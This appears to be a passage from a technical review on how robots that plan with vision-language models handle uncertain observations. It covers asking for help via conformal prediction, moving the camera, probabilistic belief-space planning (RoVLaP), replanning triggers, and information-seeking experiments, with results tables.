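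A robot can also use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a 2023 planner that produces a set of plausible next actions. The designer chooses how often the set must contain a correct action. The robot acts if the set has only one action and asks for help if it has several. KnowNo deals with uncertainty about what to do next but, as Zheng and colleagues point out, it doesn't account for whether the last step failed.

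When the model is poorly calibrated, the method keeps its guarantee by making the sets larger, so the robot asks for help too often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) tries to reduce this by having the model list what the person might have meant, give each meaning a probability, and separately judge which behaviours would suit each one. It reports that the robot asks for help less often and that the sets are smaller but still usually include the right answer.

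An error at one step can change every later step, so a bound on single decisions doesn't bound the share of failed tasks. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore chooses its threshold for asking an expert by running complete tasks and counting how many fail. *INSIGHT* (2025) instead trains a model on how uncertainty changes over time to predict when the robot needs help. It treats conformal prediction as a useful baseline that doesn't suit actions unfolding over many steps. Labels for individual steps worked best in its tests but are the most laborious to collect.

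### Moving the camera

An unsure robot can often get new evidence without asking a person. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) separate doubt about what is in the image from doubt about the plan, because only the first calls for another look. To measure doubt about the image, they take the model's confidence in its second choice, say 10%, and calculate the share of labelled images in which the correct answer got more than that. If the share is too low, the robot looks again.

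This score is better treated as an estimate of the chance of being right than as a lower bound, which is how Bhatt and colleagues present it. The standard guarantee requires a threshold fixed in advance, but here the threshold depends on the new image. In tests with ground robots, looking again and retraining the model on confident examples together raised the probability of meeting the task's rules by up to 5%.

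*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) has the robot ask a vision-language model several differently worded questions about one condition, such as whether the cup is on the table. If the answers agree, the robot asks whether the view is good enough to tell. If the answers disagree or the view is inadequate, the model suggests a direction, the robot moves that way, and the process repeats, up to a fixed number of views. The question about the view guards against cases where the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording.

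The benefit of moving the camera is clearest when the target starts out of view. In *WB-RSI* (2026), a humanoid robot that could turn and tilt its waist found and measured 14 or 15 of 20 such targets, depending on the model. Without camera movement it found and measured none, as expected, because the targets were outside the fixed view. On a set of 30 layouts, a fixed sweep of six views followed by fine adjustment found and measured 27 targets, more than any model that chose its own angles. With GPT-6 Astra, the sweep also needed 56% fewer calls than letting the model choose the angles. A simple routine for looking around may therefore be better than leaving every movement to the planner.

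These tests measure whether the robot finds an object, which is easier than judging whether a step worked. Even better images of a peg may not show whether it is fully seated. Cropping did not solve such contact failures in the tests by Navasardyan and colleagues.

### Treating facts as unknown

A planner can also record which facts are uncertain. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) gives each fact one of three values: known to be true, known to be false, or unknown. An action that requires an empty cup can't start while it is unknown whether the cup is empty, so the planner first adds an action to check. The paper's robot looked into cups from above, opened drawers, and weighed sealed boxes to find out which were empty.

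To keep planning simple, the planner assumes that each check will give the answer the plan needs. If the plan needs an empty cup and the cup turns out to be full, the planner makes a new plan. This method handles missing information well, but it assumes that every observation is correct. If the vision-language model wrongly reports that the cup is empty, the planner treats that as "known", and nothing prompts it to check again.

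### From visual answers to probabilities

*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) replaces the three values with probabilities. Its system, RoVLaP, maintains a belief state and looks for a plan that works in all the likely situations.

For each fact, the system asks a vision-language model a question such as "Is the cabinet currently open?" The model can answer "true", "false" or "null", where "null" means there is not enough evidence. The system uses the probabilities of these three words, whichever one the model outputs. If "null" is the most likely, the fact gets 50%. Otherwise the system divides the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If the model gives 60% to "true" and 20% to each of the others, the result is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%.

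Each new image updates the belief by multiplying the odds. Starting from 50%, one answer of 75% gives odds of 3 to 1, and a second gives 9 to 1, or 90%. A "null" answer leaves the odds unchanged.

This update treats every image as independent evidence. If a can behind the gripper appears to be inside it, ten images from the same angle would raise the odds that it is inside to 59,049 to 1, although the last nine add almost nothing to the first. Azran and colleagues prove that the system will eventually have a plan that works from the true state, but the proof assumes that the model favours the right answer by some minimum margin whenever the relevant fact is visible. That assumption rules out the persistent errors that cause the most trouble elsewhere.

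Under the assumption, convergence can be fairly quick. With 20 facts, each visible in at least half the images, a model that always assigns the right answer a probability of at least 60% would need 16 images of an unchanging scene to meet the paper's condition at a 90% threshold.

### Choosing a plan that works either way

RoVLaP next multiplies the probabilities of the separate facts to get the probability of each complete situation, and removes impossible situations. For example, if the can is in the gripper with probability 75% and the drawer is open with probability 90%, the probability of both is 67.5%. Starting with the most likely situation, RoVLaP then adds situations until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and searches for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from all of them.

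| Can in gripper? | Drawer open? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 67.5% |
| No | Yes | 22.5% |
| Yes | No | 7.5% |
| No | No | 2.5% |

With a threshold of 85%, the plan has to work in the first two situations. The robot could put the can down on the counter, pick it up and place it in the drawer. If the gripper was already empty, the first action has no effect and the rest still works. With a threshold of 95%, the plan also has to work in the third situation, so the robot would have to open the drawer before picking up the can. A safer plan takes more steps, and if the threshold is too high, there may be no plan that works in every case.

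In one of the study's tasks, the robot had to take a bowl to the sink, but the bowl was inside a closed cabinet. A model that planned directly from the image assumed it could reach the bowl and failed. RoVLaP opened the cabinet first, which worked whether the bowl was inside or not. In another task, a radio behind the gripper made the robot appear to be holding a book, and RoVLaP chose a plan that allowed for both possibilities.

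### When to replan

Many planners compare the state they expected after an action with the one they observe, and replan if the two differ. This works badly with vision-language models because their answers can change sharply from one image to the next. If a planner tracks 20 facts and the model misjudges each one independently in 2% of images, it will get at least one fact wrong in about a third of images (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), and the planner would keep discarding good plans.

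RoVLaP replans for three reasons instead:

- **Improbable plan.** The total probability of the situations that the plan covers, updated for the actions so far, has fallen below the threshold. One odd answer is seldom enough to cause this, but several confident ones are.
- **Unsafe action.** The next action's requirements do not hold in every situation the plan is supposed to cover. This is meant to protect against a model that is confident at first and wavers as the robot gets closer.
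- **Plan exhausted.** The robot has carried out the whole plan, but the probability that it has reached the goal is still too low.

Azran and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1 on simulated household tasks, after removing the information about hidden objects that the benchmark normally includes. They compared it with the same model planning directly from images, and with a version that turned the model's answers into a single assumed state.

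| Tasks | Measure | Plans from images | One assumed state | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Success | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| | Planner calls | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Medium | Success | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| | Planner calls | 15.0 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Hard | Success | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| | Planner calls | 17.4 | 10.3 | 1.9 |

RoVLaP and the version that assumes a single state produced valid first plans equally often on the medium tasks (50%) and the hard tasks (22%). RoVLaP's advantage on these tasks must therefore have come largely from what happened after the first plan, which fits the argument that constant replanning does harm.

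The differences are large, but the percentages correspond to only 15, 14 and 9 trials per method. Azran and colleagues also left out the kinds of task on which the planning software sometimes never finished. They did this for every method, regardless of outcome, but a robot in a home would be stuck when that happened. RoVLaP also doesn't yet plan actions to gather information, so it can allow for uncertainty but doesn't deliberately reduce it.

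### Testing assumptions before acting

InfoSeeker, the planner in Fang and Ke's *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025), prompts a language model to run small experiments before it plans the task. If a robot's arm seems to miss its targets, the model sends it to several positions, compares each one with where the arm ended up, summarises the difference and plans around it.

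They tested it in text-based simulations where something was unknown or wrong in a hidden way. For each task, the table compares its success rate with the highest rate among four other planners.

| Hidden problem | Gemini 2.0 Flash: best other | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best other | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm misses by a constant distance | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
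| Movement controls are reversed | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Paint container is already dirty | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Paint tubes have wrong labels | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| Unknown inventory, one stack of blocks | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Unknown inventory, several stacks | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

InfoSeeker's improvement on the miscalibrated arm is large with Gemini but much smaller with GPT-4o, so the method depends heavily on the model's ability to design and interpret a test. The tasks with wrongly labelled paints most closely resemble a false report, and InfoSeeker still failed most of them. With several stacks, it did worse than the best alternative.

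Warning the other planners about the uncertainty helped little. On the single-stack task with Gemini, the best of them reached 28% with the warning, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. But the simulated arm's position readings were accurate, so experiments gave reliable evidence. On a real robot, a faulty camera could mislead the planner during an experiment as well as during the task. InfoSeeker's summaries were also sometimes misleading, which could introduce new false beliefs.

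### Dropping conditions that prove unreliable

If a robot repeatedly gets wrong answers about the same condition, it may be better to stop using that condition in planning. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents ReSYNC, which does this while learning from failures in simulation. For example, after a closed drawer has blocked a grasp, it learns a skill for pulling the drawer and a condition for whether the drawer is open. ReSYNC keeps new conditions only if they help a conventional planner, which uses no language model, to reproduce the successful sequences and find plans with less searching.

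ReSYNC discards unreliable conditions and learns replacements. In a block-stacking task, its success rate did not fall significantly when the researchers added noise of 16% and 38%, relative to the average decision boundary, to its initial conditions. Conditions can also become unreliable later, when a new skill creates situations that the robot hasn't seen. In the same domain, retraining old conditions after the robot learned new skills raised the success rate on tasks like those in training from 28% to 67%.

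ReSYNC makes these corrections during training, so it wouldn't help a robot that gets a single false report in the middle of a task. It also relies on the robot being able to detect its own failures, so a false report of success during training could hide a failure it was supposed to learn from.
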